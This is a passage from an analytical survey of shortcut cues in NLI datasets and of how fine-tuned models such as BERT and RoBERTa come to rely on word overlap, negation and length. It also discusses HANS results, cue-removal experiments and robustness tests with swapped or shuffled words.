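Gardner and colleagues nevertheless found signs that models pick up on such words. They gave single words, with no other text, to ALBERT, an encoder fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* against the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the first group, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a RoBERTa model trained on RTE, a dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. One-word inputs are very unnatural, though, and Gardner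 and colleagues acknowledge that a model may treat the same words differently inside a sentence.

### Informative words and words that matter

The z-statistic shows whether a word is informative, meaning that its presence changes the probabilities of the labels. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, pointed out that this is separate from whether the label is invariant to the word, meaning that replacing the word never changes the label. He used a toy grammar of short restaurant reviews to show that a word can be informative even when the label is invariant to it, and that a label can depend on a word that is not informative.

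Suppose that out of every 100 reviews, 40 praise pizza, 40 criticise sushi, 10 criticise pizza and 10 praise sushi. The word "pizza" helps predict the label, since 80 per cent of the reviews containing it are positive. But changing the food does not change the label, since "The pizza was delicious" is still positive if we replace "pizza" with "sushi". The correlation between "pizza" and positive reviews is therefore spurious in the classic sense, and a model that uses it will do badly wherever reviewers prefer sushi.

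Now suppose that reviewers write "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" equally often. Half of the reviews containing any one of these words are positive, so no single word predicts the label and the data meet Gardner and colleagues' standard. Yet replacing "delicious" with "disappointing", or "was" with "wasn't", always reverses the label.

Eisenstein also questioned whether a correlation must come from bias. People who like their food probably write "was delicious" more often than "wasn't disappointing". That preference makes "delicious" informative, but is hard to call a flaw in the data. A curator would have to balance each choice in the grammar exactly to remove every such correlation. The number of choices grows with the grammar, so Eisenstein expects almost no realistic dataset to meet this standard.

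He still accepts part of the standard and recommends looking for words that are informative even though the label is invariant to them, such as "pizza". Counts can show that a word is informative, but determining whether the label is invariant to it requires knowledge of the task.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Unlike "pizza", most of the well-known cues in NLI can affect the correct label. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) give the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". The hypothesis contradicts the premise, but would no longer do so if *not* were removed, so a model that ignored *not* could not determine the right label.

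Joshi and colleagues describe such features with two probabilities from the theory of causation:

- The *probability of necessity* applies to examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature.
- The *probability of sufficiency* applies to examples that have neither. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

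An irrelevant feature has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency for a label. Negation often has a high probability of necessity for contradiction but a low probability of sufficiency. For example, if the premise says that two dogs are running through a field, "The dogs are chasing a stick" is neutral, and adding "not" leaves it neutral.

These probabilities vary from pair to pair. "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" contradicts "The woman was happy" because of *angrily*, so *not* is unnecessary there. Joshi and colleagues average over such contexts and define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that this definition makes nearly every feature of language spurious to some degree, since context can almost always change a word's effect.

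Joshi and colleagues put word overlap in the same category as negation. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "doctor" in the hypothesis with "guard" lowers the overlap and makes the pair neutral. Even the word *cat* can be necessary for a label. "A cat is running" contradicts a caption about a dog running alone, but "A dog is running" does not. A correlation between a word and a label can reflect both the word's meaning and the habits of the people who used it, as Joshi and colleagues point out for negation.

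Joshi and colleagues had to add a clearly irrelevant feature to MNLI to study one, so they put two exclamation marks at the end of a quarter of the hypotheses and arranged for 90 per cent of those pairs to be neutral. They then made balanced training sets, in which neither the exclamation marks nor word overlap predicted the label. They trained RoBERTa on pairs with one value of the feature and tested it on pairs with the other.

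Accuracy was similar on both groups for the exclamation marks. But a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, even though overlap had not predicted the label in its training data. Joshi and colleagues suggest that high-overlap and low-overlap pairs require different knowledge. A high-overlap entailment may depend only on "whole week" and "entire week" meaning the same thing, while a low-overlap one may depend on knowing that northern Canada is cold.

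In another experiment, they removed information about each feature from the model's internal representations. Removing information about overlap sharply reduced accuracy on the pairs they examined, such as high-overlap pairs that are not entailments. Removing information about the exclamation marks made little difference. A model should therefore be invariant to the exclamation marks, but it needs to use negation and overlap together with the rest of the pair.

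### How much balancing would be enough

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that any word can mislead a model and argue that any combination of words can too. Their example is a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. The set is balanced because each word occurs once with each label. A model could learn what the words mean, but it could also memorise the four pairs. If it memorises them, it will call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it can only guess at "good" alone.

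Balancing pairs of words as well, then triples and so on, would remove more spurious correlations but also useful ones. For example, "not bad" is positive because of what the two words mean together, and a model couldn't learn that from a dataset with equally many positive and negative examples of the phrase. If a curator balanced every combination up to the length of the longest text, the model would have nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some level of balancing removes all the spurious correlations while keeping enough of the useful ones.

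Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that finding that level of balancing would be desirable. People usually like receiving gifts, and a reader who knows nothing else about a situation sensibly assumes so. Balancing the data would remove such default assumptions. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think models should not use as defaults.

This second argument is more persuasive for training data than for tests. A model may need default assumptions to cope with incomplete information, but a test designer may reasonably want to prevent it from scoring well on those assumptions alone. The argument about combinations applies to both training and test data, because a test set with balanced words may still contain cues made of several words.

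### What a partial-input score leaves open

A hypothesis-only classifier can detect a combination of words only if they are all in the hypothesis. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes an artificial version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Each code word occurred equally often with all three labels, but the two together always determined the label. A model that sees both sentences can therefore score 100 per cent without understanding either, using a cue that is useless to a classifier that sees only one.

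They then looked for a similar cue in the real SNLI. BERT scored 70.1 per cent with the hypothesis alone and 74.6 per cent when it also saw the last noun of the premise. With the extra noun, BERT solved 15 per cent of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong.

In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the last noun of the premise is "camera". The hypothesis-only model predicted "entailment", but BERT, given "camera" as well, correctly predicted "contradiction". The most similar training examples included captions of children smiling at a camera, paired with hypotheses in which a child is crying. A camera doesn't rule out crying, so the model had probably learned what SNLI's photos tend to show.

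Another example pairs the extra noun "train" with "A boy is playing with toys". A toy train is some evidence of toys, so the 15 per cent probably includes some genuine, if partial, inference as well as shortcuts. But the camera example still shows that a low hypothesis-only score doesn't prove a dataset is free of cues.

A high score is ambiguous too. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) fine-tuned one RoBERTa model on SNLI's hypotheses alone, which scored 70 per cent, and another on full pairs, which scored 91 per cent. They then tested whether the second model used the premise by selecting examples that were easy to solve with cues and rewriting the premises by hand so that the correct label changed.

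One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise contradicted it, because the girl was walking an ox through a lush green field. The new premise had her sitting on an ox that carried her through the middle of the Sahara, which made the pair an entailment. The hypothesis stayed the same, so a model that used nothing else would have given both pairs the same label.

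The full-input model gave the correct new label for 90 per cent of the pairs that changed from contradiction to entailment. It scored 76 to 78 per cent on four of the other five kinds of change, but only 42 per cent on pairs that changed from neutral to entailment. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI often contain added details, which remain in the hypothesis when a new premise supports them. These details may have biased the model towards "neutral". The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 50 pairs for each kind of change. Still, the model clearly used many of the new premises, even though its training data had strong cues in the hypotheses.

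The result holds more strongly for some datasets than for others. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced premises with randomly chosen ones, which should make almost every pair neutral. Fine-tuned models that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" changed their answer in 97 to 100 per cent of cases on RTE, but in only 47 to 82 per cent on MNLI. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, a model given partial input scored as high as 98.5 per cent, yet models trained on the full input nearly always changed their answer. High partial-input scores thus occurred both where models used the whole input and where they often did not. Elazar and colleagues left out SNLI because random premises often produced contradictions, so their findings do not conflict with Srikanth and Rudinger's.

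Comparing a hypothesis-only model's answers with a full-input model's does not settle the matter either. In *PECO*, Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021) treated agreement between the two as evidence that full-input models cheat. On SNLI, their hypothesis-only model scored 71.6 per cent and their full-input model 90.6 per cent. Both must therefore have been right on at least 62 per cent of the pairs, and would have agreed on those however the full-input model reached its answers. Saxon and colleagues also compared which words most affected each model's output. That comes closer to how the models work, but both outputs could depend heavily on *not* even if the full-input model combined it with the premise.

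### What a correlation alone can establish

In the earlier example, a word occurs in 900 hypotheses, 400 of them contradictions. This imbalance is very unlikely to be due to chance. A program that answered "contradiction" whenever the word appeared would be right 400 times, compared with about 300 for random guessing. It would have a similar advantage on any test set whose writers had the same habits.

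The counts don't show where the imbalance comes from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that already exist in the world, such as water birds appearing against water, from those introduced when someone assembles a dataset. Both kinds produce the same *z*. The counts also don't show whether the correct label depends on the word. To find out, the analyst has to replace the word in a sample of pairs and have people relabel them.

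Whether a model uses the word is a separate question, which only a test of the model itself can answer.

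## How a trained model comes to rely on the cues

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce the average loss on the training pairs. The usual loss for one pair is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The loss is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. The loss depends only on p, not on how the model arrived at it, so a cue that raises p lowers the loss just as an inference would.

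### How much loss a cue leaves

Suppose a training set has 10,000 pairs, half labelled entailment and half non-entailment. In 1,000 of the pairs, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, and 900 of these high-overlap pairs are entailments. The other 100 are counterexamples to the rule that overlap means entailment. On the high-overlap pairs, a model could guess and give each label a probability of 0.5, use the cue and give entailment 0.9 every time, or work out whether the premise entails the hypothesis and give the correct label 0.99.

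| Method | Loss on each of the 900 entailments | Loss on each of the 100 counterexamples | Average over the 1,000 pairs | Contribution to the average over all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.069 |
| Use the cue | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 | 0.033 |
| Draw the inference | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

Moving from guessing to the cue reduces the loss slightly more than moving from the cue to the inference, and it only requires comparing two lists of words, while the inference requires grammar. Learning the inference would reduce the average loss over the whole training set by about 0.03, less than 5 per cent of the initial 0.693, and would raise accuracy by one percentage point.

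Once the model gives entailment a probability of 0.9, its reliance on overlap stops changing. Each pair's effect on the weight for overlap is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the correct answer. That gap is 0.1 for each of the 900 entailments and 0.9, in the opposite direction, for each of the 100 counterexamples, so each group's total is 90 and the two cancel out. To reduce the loss further, the model needs a feature that separates the counterexamples from the rest, such as who paid whom in "The actor was paid by the judge" and "The actor paid the judge". It could also memorise the 100 counterexamples, which would lower the training loss but not help with new pairs.

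MNLI resembles this invented set. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) cites a figure from HANS's creators that about 90 per cent of MNLI's training pairs with lexical overlap are entailments. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) counts only 727 non-entailments in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. That is about one training pair in 540, or roughly one in every 17 batches of 32 pairs.

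### How easily a model can extract each feature

BERT's internal representations contain information about who did what to whom. Lovering and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered it with more than 90 per cent accuracy. To explain why a fine-tuned model might still use word overlap, they proposed that its choice of feature depends on two quantities. One is how easily the model can extract the target feature, which determines the label, compared with the spurious one. The other is the share of training examples that have the spurious feature without the target, since only these are evidence against the shortcut.

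They measured extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits it takes to transmit a feature's values to someone who already has the representations. A classifier trains on a first block of examples and predicts the second, then trains on both and predicts the third, and so on. Each prediction adds −log₂ p bits to the total, where p is the probability given to the right answer. A probability of 0.5 adds one bit, and 0.99 adds 0.014. Even if a classifier eventually detects two features equally well, the one it learns sooner takes fewer bits in total.

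Lovering and colleagues first trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the target was the presence of a 1, each feature required 300 to 400 bits, and the network made no errors once 0.1 per cent of its 200,000 training examples contained a 2 without a 1. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the target feature required about 398,000 bits, roughly a thousand times as many as the 2. The network then kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

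Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pre-trained models to judge whether sentences are grammatical. In one task, the target was agreement between subject and verb, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. With "wounds" instead of "wound", the sentence has only the spurious one. Across 20 such tasks, models did better when the target was easier to extract relative to the spurious feature. The rank correlation was 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.79 for BERT, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5, but only 0.14 for a recurrent network with fixed word vectors.

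They caution that this does not show that extractability causes the choice. Each task also had only one spurious feature, and none of the tasks was NLI, so applying the result to word overlap in MNLI is an extrapolation. It is plausible because comparing words is much easier than working out grammatical roles.

More pre-training can shift a model's preference from surface features to grammatical ones. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) describes fine-tuning RoBERTa on ambiguous data that a grammatical rule and a surface rule explained equally well. RoBERTa learned the grammatical features early in pre-training but needed far more text before it preferred them to the surface ones. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that models fine-tuned with rewards also favour features that are easier to extract.

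### The few pairs that contradict the cue

Pre-trained models do better on HANS than models trained from scratch. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, a BERT network with random starting weights scored 49.9 per cent, about chance. The pre-trained version scored 62.5, and the large version of RoBERTa scored 77.1. One explanation is that pre-training taught them enough about language to handle sentence patterns missing from MNLI. Tu and colleagues tested this by removing the counterexamples from the training data.

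They removed MNLI's non-entailments in order of word overlap, starting with the highest. Scores on HANS fell as they removed more pairs, and most of the pre-trained models were near chance by the time 6.4 per cent had been removed. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause a comparable drop. Pre-training had therefore helped the models generalise from a few counterexamples, but they still needed those examples. The removals went far beyond the 727 pairs with complete overlap, so pairs with high but incomplete overlap probably helped too.

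The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on how hard they are. Tu and colleagues also studied Quora Question Pairs, a dataset for judging whether two questions mean the same thing. It contains 247 pairs that use the same words but differ in meaning. Pre-training barely improved scores on PAWS, a challenge set of such pairs. When they trained models directly on the challenge sets, the models quickly reached 100 per cent accuracy on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90 per cent on PAWS, even with nearly 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex grammar. This fits Lovering and colleagues' account, in which a feature that is harder to extract requires more evidence.

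### Cues first, exceptions later

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, planted a cue in MNLI to see when BERT would start using it. They added a digit to the hypothesis in 30 per cent of the training pairs, with 0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. In different versions of the data, the digit matched the correct label in 90, 80, 70 or 60 per cent of those pairs. They tested BERT during training on two sets of otherwise identical pairs, one with only correct digits and one with only wrong digits.

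Early in training, BERT scored 100 per cent with the correct digits and almost 0 with the wrong ones. This pattern was clearest when the digit was right 90 per cent of the time. Even then, the training data contained nearly 12,000 pairs with a wrong digit, yet BERT still adopted the cue first. A digit is extremely easy to detect and has nothing to do with the sentence's meaning, so the order may be less clear-cut for cues such as negation or word overlap.

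Tu and colleagues found the same order of learning, but more slowly, with a cue that occurs naturally in the data. When they fine-tuned BERT on ordinary MNLI data, accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs (passes through the training data), but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on non-entailments with at least 80 per cent overlap took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Researchers who stop training when the MNLI score levels off may therefore stop before the model has learned much from the counterexamples.

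### A hundred runs of the same training

Models trained on the same data for the same number of epochs can differ greatly in how much they rely on overlap. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pre-trained weights and lasted three epochs. The runs differed only in the order of the training pairs and the random starting weights of the final layer, which turns BERT's output into labels.

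On MNLI's matched development set, all 100 runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, two runs agreed on 93.1 per cent of the labels. Every run got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs right and the same 526 wrong.

HANS scores varied much more. The table gives the runs' accuracy on pairs where the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise but does not follow from it.

| What the model must notice | Lowest run (%) | Highest run (%) | Mean (%) |
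|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject and object | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| A prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| A relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 |
| Nouns joined by "and" | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| A passive verb | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| All five together | 5 | 55 | 28 |

An example from the first row is the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" with the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor". Some runs got every such pair wrong, while the best got two-thirds right. The runs varied less on HANS's two other kinds of misleading pair, scoring between 1 and 14 per cent when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise and between 3 and 24 per cent when it was a complete clause or phrase. On pairs where the shallow rules gave the right answer, every run scored at least 93 per cent.

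These differences could hardly have shown up in MNLI scores. If counterexamples with complete overlap are as rare in the development set as in the training set, the development set contains about 18 of them. Getting all 18 right instead of all wrong would raise a model's score by only 0.2 percentage points.

McCoy and colleagues conjecture that the loss has many local minima, which are combinations of weights that no small change can improve. If several are about equally good on MNLI, small random differences determine which one a run reaches. Later work gives this some support. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a study by Juneja and colleagues, who found that runs that did well on HANS's overlap pairs lay in a different basin of the loss from runs that did badly. Within a basin, one can move gradually from one model's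 weights to another's without the loss rising much. Separate basins suggest that the two groups had learned different solutions, not just reached different stages of learning the same one.

A HANS score from a single run is therefore weak evidence about an architecture. If one BERT run scores 10 per cent on the overlap pairs and one run of another model scores 50 per cent, the second model may be no better than BERT on average.

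### From a cue in the data to a cue in use

Because models differ in this way, we cannot tell from a dataset's cues alone which ones a particular model uses. *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) looks for signs of use by comparing a model's accuracy on test pairs that contain a cue with its accuracy on the rest. On MNLI, fastText was 19.5 points more accurate on pairs containing "no" than on the rest, while BERT was only 1.2 points more accurate. For "never", the differences were 29.2 points for fastText and 9.9 for BERT. BERT therefore seems to depend on these words less than fastText does. However, pairs containing "never" may be easier for other reasons, in which case even a model that ignored the word would do better on them.

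An experiment that removes the cue from a pair avoids this problem, provided little else changes. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) ran such an experiment in *UNMASK* with the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, each fine-tuned on MNLI with three random seeds.

To find cues, the researchers gave GPT-4o a sample of 5,000 MNLI pairs, in batches and without their labels. They asked it for surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any pair. This produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after the researchers repaired or discarded faulty programs and merged duplicates. They tested each pattern's link with a label on one part of the sample and again on a separate part. They then ranked the patterns that passed by a combination of strength, frequency and precision, and kept the top ten. The method misses cues that a short program can't detect, such as a writer's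 style.

They measured the strength of a cue by the odds ratio, which is the odds of a label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent. For example, 83 per cent of pairs with *always*, *all* or *every* in the premise and *never*, *none* or *no* in the hypothesis were contradictions, so the odds of contradiction were about 5 to 1. Among other pairs, the odds were about 1 to 2, which makes the odds ratio about 10.

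### Removing the cue and keeping the label

Before editing anything, Ravuru and Srivastava checked how often each model predicted a cue's usual label on pairs where the cue was present but that label was wrong. Both models did so more often than on pairs without the cue, for all ten cues. They then tested each cue in four steps:

1. GPT-4o rewrites a pair that has both the cue and its usual label. It must remove the cue, keep the label and change as little else as possible.
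2. The cue's program confirms that the cue has gone.
3. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new pair without seeing the intended label. If its answer differs, GPT-4o receives feedback and tries again.
4. The fine-tuned model processes both versions. The shift is the probability it gives the cue's usual label after the edit, minus the probability before.

They counted a cue as used if the probability fell by an average of more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test was significant at the 1 per cent level.

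In one contradiction, the premise says that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and that all temples of one type are Hindu and all of another are Buddhist. The hypothesis says that neither may take that form because no one knows the style. GPT-4o removed both uses of *all* from the premise and changed the hypothesis to say that the temples *cannot* use the form because the style is *unknown*. The pair is still a contradiction, but four of the ten cues are gone.

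The example also shows a weakness in the programs. The negation program misses *cannot* because the word is not on its list. GPT-4o was told not to replace a listed word with an unlisted synonym, but this edit comes close to doing that. If such edits are common, the shifts understate how much the models depend on negation in general.

### Which cues the two models used

BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six, and these results were the same for all three seeds. The shifts below are averages over the seeds. They are almost certainly BERT's, because RoBERTa's shifts were smaller than 3 points for three of these cues.

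| Cue | Usual label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Shift (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
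| *Never*, *none*, *nothing* or *nowhere* in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| *There*, *was*, *is* or *are* in the premise, *no* or *none* in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| *And*, *but* or *however* in the premise, *never* or *always* in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
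| Words like *all* or *never* in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| *Always*, *all* or *every* in the premise, *never*, *none* or *no* in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

Three of the nine cues are versions of word overlap, and most of the rest involve negation, so they are not nine separate shortcuts. When a pair contained several cues, GPT-4o removed as many as it could, and Ravuru and Srivastava credited the whole shift to each cue it removed. They acknowledge that the shift is therefore an upper limit on what any one cue contributes. The results support the conclusion that BERT uses word overlap, negation and length, but they can't show how much each individual pattern contributes.

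Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model uses the last cue in the table, despite its odds ratio of 10.01. The evidence for this is weak. They had only 27 edited pairs, and by their own estimate a test of that size had a 34 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they observed. They would have needed about 80 pairs for an 80 per cent chance. BERT's average shift of −7.4 points was larger than its shifts for two cues that passed the test with 75 and 78 pairs. The cue is also almost a special case of the one above it in the table, which BERT did use. The result for BERT is better read as inconclusive.

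The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is more convincing because both models processed the same edited pairs. For the cue that combines *there* or *was* with *no*, BERT's probability fell clearly, while RoBERTa's barely changed (t = −0.11). However, RoBERTa still responded to negation words in the larger test of 421 pairs.

A human reviewer checked 50 of the edited NLI pairs and found that five no longer clearly had their original label. In some, for instance, *never* had become *rarely*. If one pair in ten became fully neutral, even a perfect model's average probability for the old label could fall by about 10 points, as much as many of the shifts in the table. The reviewer judged all five to be borderline, so the true effect is probably much smaller. Both models were tested on the same edits, so RoBERTa's small shifts on the three cues that only BERT used suggest that changed labels were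 not the main cause of BERT's shifts. This comparison doesn't help with the overlap cues, because both models' probabilities fell.

As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They found ten cues in each of two datasets, mostly words such as *terrible* and *excellent*, with average odds ratios of about 5. There was enough text to test five cues in one dataset and eight in the other, and the method did not find that BERT used any of them. The average shifts were −0.3 and −0.7 points, so rewriting a text does not by itself make the model much less confident. BERT may still use words like *terrible*, because each edit had to keep the review negative, so other words still expressed the opinion. The control covered only one model and one seed.

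A model can use a cue and still answer correctly when the cue points to the wrong label. RoBERTa used all three overlap cues, becoming less confident when edits removed overlap from pairs where it pointed to the right label. Yet RoBERTa correctly rejected 80.5 per cent of the HANS hypotheses that rearrange words from the premise, where overlap points to the wrong label, compared with 9.5 per cent for BERT.

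## Why a model can look robust when its input is altered

Many robustness tests alter a pair of sentences and check whether the model still gives the right answer. A model can pass without working out what the altered pair means. It will pass if it relies on a cue that remains after the alteration and still points to the right label. It will also pass if it overlooks the alteration and the right label hasn't changed.

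### Swapped opposites

Sanchez Carmona and colleagues provided the clearest early demonstration by testing three networks that models like BERT have since superseded. ESIM and a simpler network, the conditional encoder, read the words of each sentence in order. DAM, the decomposable attention model, compares words across the two sentences and ignores word order.

In the test with "sunset" and "sunrise", the researchers took contradictions from SNLI's training data and swapped the opposites between the two sentences, which left the correct label unchanged. The models had already seen all the words and sentence structures in training.

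DAM scored 94.6 per cent both before and after the swap, which looks like perfect robustness. The conditional encoder's score fell from 82.0 to 73.2 per cent.

But the usual label of the two words was already contradiction in 89 per cent of the swapped pairs. On the other 69 pairs, DAM's accuracy fell to 63.7 per cent. It correctly labelled 24 of the 29 pairs that had a different usual label, but only 20 of the 40 whose words had never occurred in that order. It labelled 12 of those 40 as entailment.

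The unseen pairs are the stronger evidence against DAM understanding opposites. It had seen all 40 in their original order, so if it had learned that opposition works in both directions, reversing them should have made little difference. With only 40 pairs, its true accuracy on the reversed order could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 65 per cent, still far below the 97.8 per cent it scored on word orders it had seen.

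A model could also work out the answer from the rest of the sentence. For example, one premise describes a soccer game at sunset and its hypothesis describes a basketball game at sunrise, so a model could ignore the time of day and still find a contradiction between the sports. To rule this out, the researchers also made pairs that were identical except for the opposites. DAM still scored 92.9 per cent overall after the swap, but only 49.2 per cent on pairs whose opposites did not usually occur with contradiction.

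The conditional encoder scored just 50.8 per cent on these simplified pairs even before the swap. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues suggest that hypotheses repeating almost the whole premise were too unlike its training data. A low score on altered pairs can therefore come from an unfamiliar format as well as from a failure to make the inference.

### When the correct label changes

The same researchers also swapped general words with specific ones, such as "bridge" and "footbridge", and relabelled the altered examples by hand. About 42 per cent of the labels changed. The last column below is calculated from that share and the other scores.

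| Model | Before the swap (%) | After the swap (%) | Label changed (%) | Label unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 89.8 | 64.8 | 31.5 | about 89 |
| DAM | 81.9 | 69.1 | 50.9 | about 82 |
| Conditional encoder | 82.8 | 54.3 | 27.1 | about 74 |

If the researchers had kept only the pairs whose label stayed the same, ESIM and DAM would have seemed almost unaffected. On the pairs whose label changed, ESIM and the conditional encoder did worse than random guessing, mostly because they repeated their old answers.

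DAM also no longer looked robust to swapped opposites when the swap could change the label. In one contradiction, the premise has an elderly woman sitting on a bench and the hypothesis mentions a young mother. Replacing "young" with "aged" makes the pair neutral. DAM scored 65.3 per cent on pairs whose label changed in this way.

A simple model shows when overlooking a change helps. Suppose a network overlooks the alteration in a share *s* of pairs and repeats its old answer, and judges the other pairs afresh. Let *a* be its accuracy on the original pairs and *b* its accuracy when it judges an altered pair afresh. Let *e* be how often its old answer happens to match a changed label, which requires the old answer to have been wrong. Its scores are then:

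score when labels stay the same = s × a + (1 − s) × b

score when labels change = s × e + (1 − s) × b

With *a* at 90 per cent, *b* at 70 and *e* at 5, the scores are:

| Share of alterations overlooked (%) | Labels stay the same (%) | Labels change (%) | Half of each (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 50 | 80 | 37.5 | 58.8 |
| 100 | 90 | 5 | 47.5 |

A model that repeats its original answer after the input is altered scores higher on pairs whose label stays the same, if it finds the original pairs easier than the altered ones, but lower on pairs whose label changes, if a fresh judgement is right more often than a repeated answer. In a mixed test, the two effects cancel out when the share of unchanged labels is (b − e)/(a − e), or about 76 per cent here. Above that share, the less sensitive model gets the higher score.

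Insensitivity also varies with the input. On simplified pairs that differed only in the general and specific words, about 93 per cent of labels changed, yet DAM scored 78.3 per cent on the pairs whose labels changed and ESIM scored 55.1 per cent. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues found that models repeated their old labels more often when the altered pair was closer to the training data. Since the original pairs came from the training set, the models may have partly remembered their labels. They might have been less insensitive to the same swaps on new pairs.

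Unfamiliar word pairs did not always clearly cause errors. When a general and a specific word appeared in an unseen order within the original sentences, accuracy was slightly higher than on the swapped pairs as a whole. On the simplified pairs it was 5 to 12 points lower, but the researchers found no statistically significant link between unseen orders and errors for any of the three models. They suggest that word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, had captured which word was more general. This fits DAM and ESIM, which started with pre-trained embeddings, but the conditional encoder started with random ones, so it must have learned any such relations from SNLI.

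### Shuffled words

Shuffling the words can leave a sentence pair with no correct label. If a model keeps its original answer, a tester can't mark it right or wrong, but the unchanged answer suggests that the model did not need the sentence structure.

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, shuffled MNLI hypotheses until no two neighbouring words remained together. RoBERTa gave 79.4 per cent of the pairs the same label as before. Sorting the words alphabetically left 79.1 per cent of the labels unchanged.

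In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) made 100 shuffled versions of each MNLI pair, except those with very short sentences. They shuffled the words within both sentences so that every word was in a new position. For 98.7 per cent of pairs, RoBERTa-large gave the original correct label to at least one shuffled version. Its accuracy on the unshuffled pairs was 90.6 per cent.

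The 98.7 per cent figure is weak evidence of robustness by itself, because an example counts towards it if the model gives the correct label in at least one of 100 attempts. A program that guessed at random among the three labels would score higher, since its chance of missing the correct label every time is (2/3)^100, which is practically zero. Sinha and colleagues found that RoBERTa was usually confident when it gave the correct label, so it was not simply guessing. But a model that confidently gave different labels to different versions of the same example could also score this high.

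Sinha and colleagues found that when RoBERTa had labelled the original sentence pair correctly, it gave the same label to an average of 70.7 per cent of the shuffled versions. When it had been wrong, it gave the correct label to an average of 38.3 per cent. A model that ignored word order entirely would score 100 and 0 per cent, so RoBERTa used word order to some extent. They also found that it gave a shuffled version the correct label more often when the words had the kinds of neighbours they usually have.

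RoBERTa fine-tuned on shuffled MNLI pairs scored 87.7 per cent on intact ones, only 2.9 points less than after normal training. This means that a model can do well on MNLI with little use of word order. RoBERTa could still have learned about word order in pre-training, which used ordinary text.

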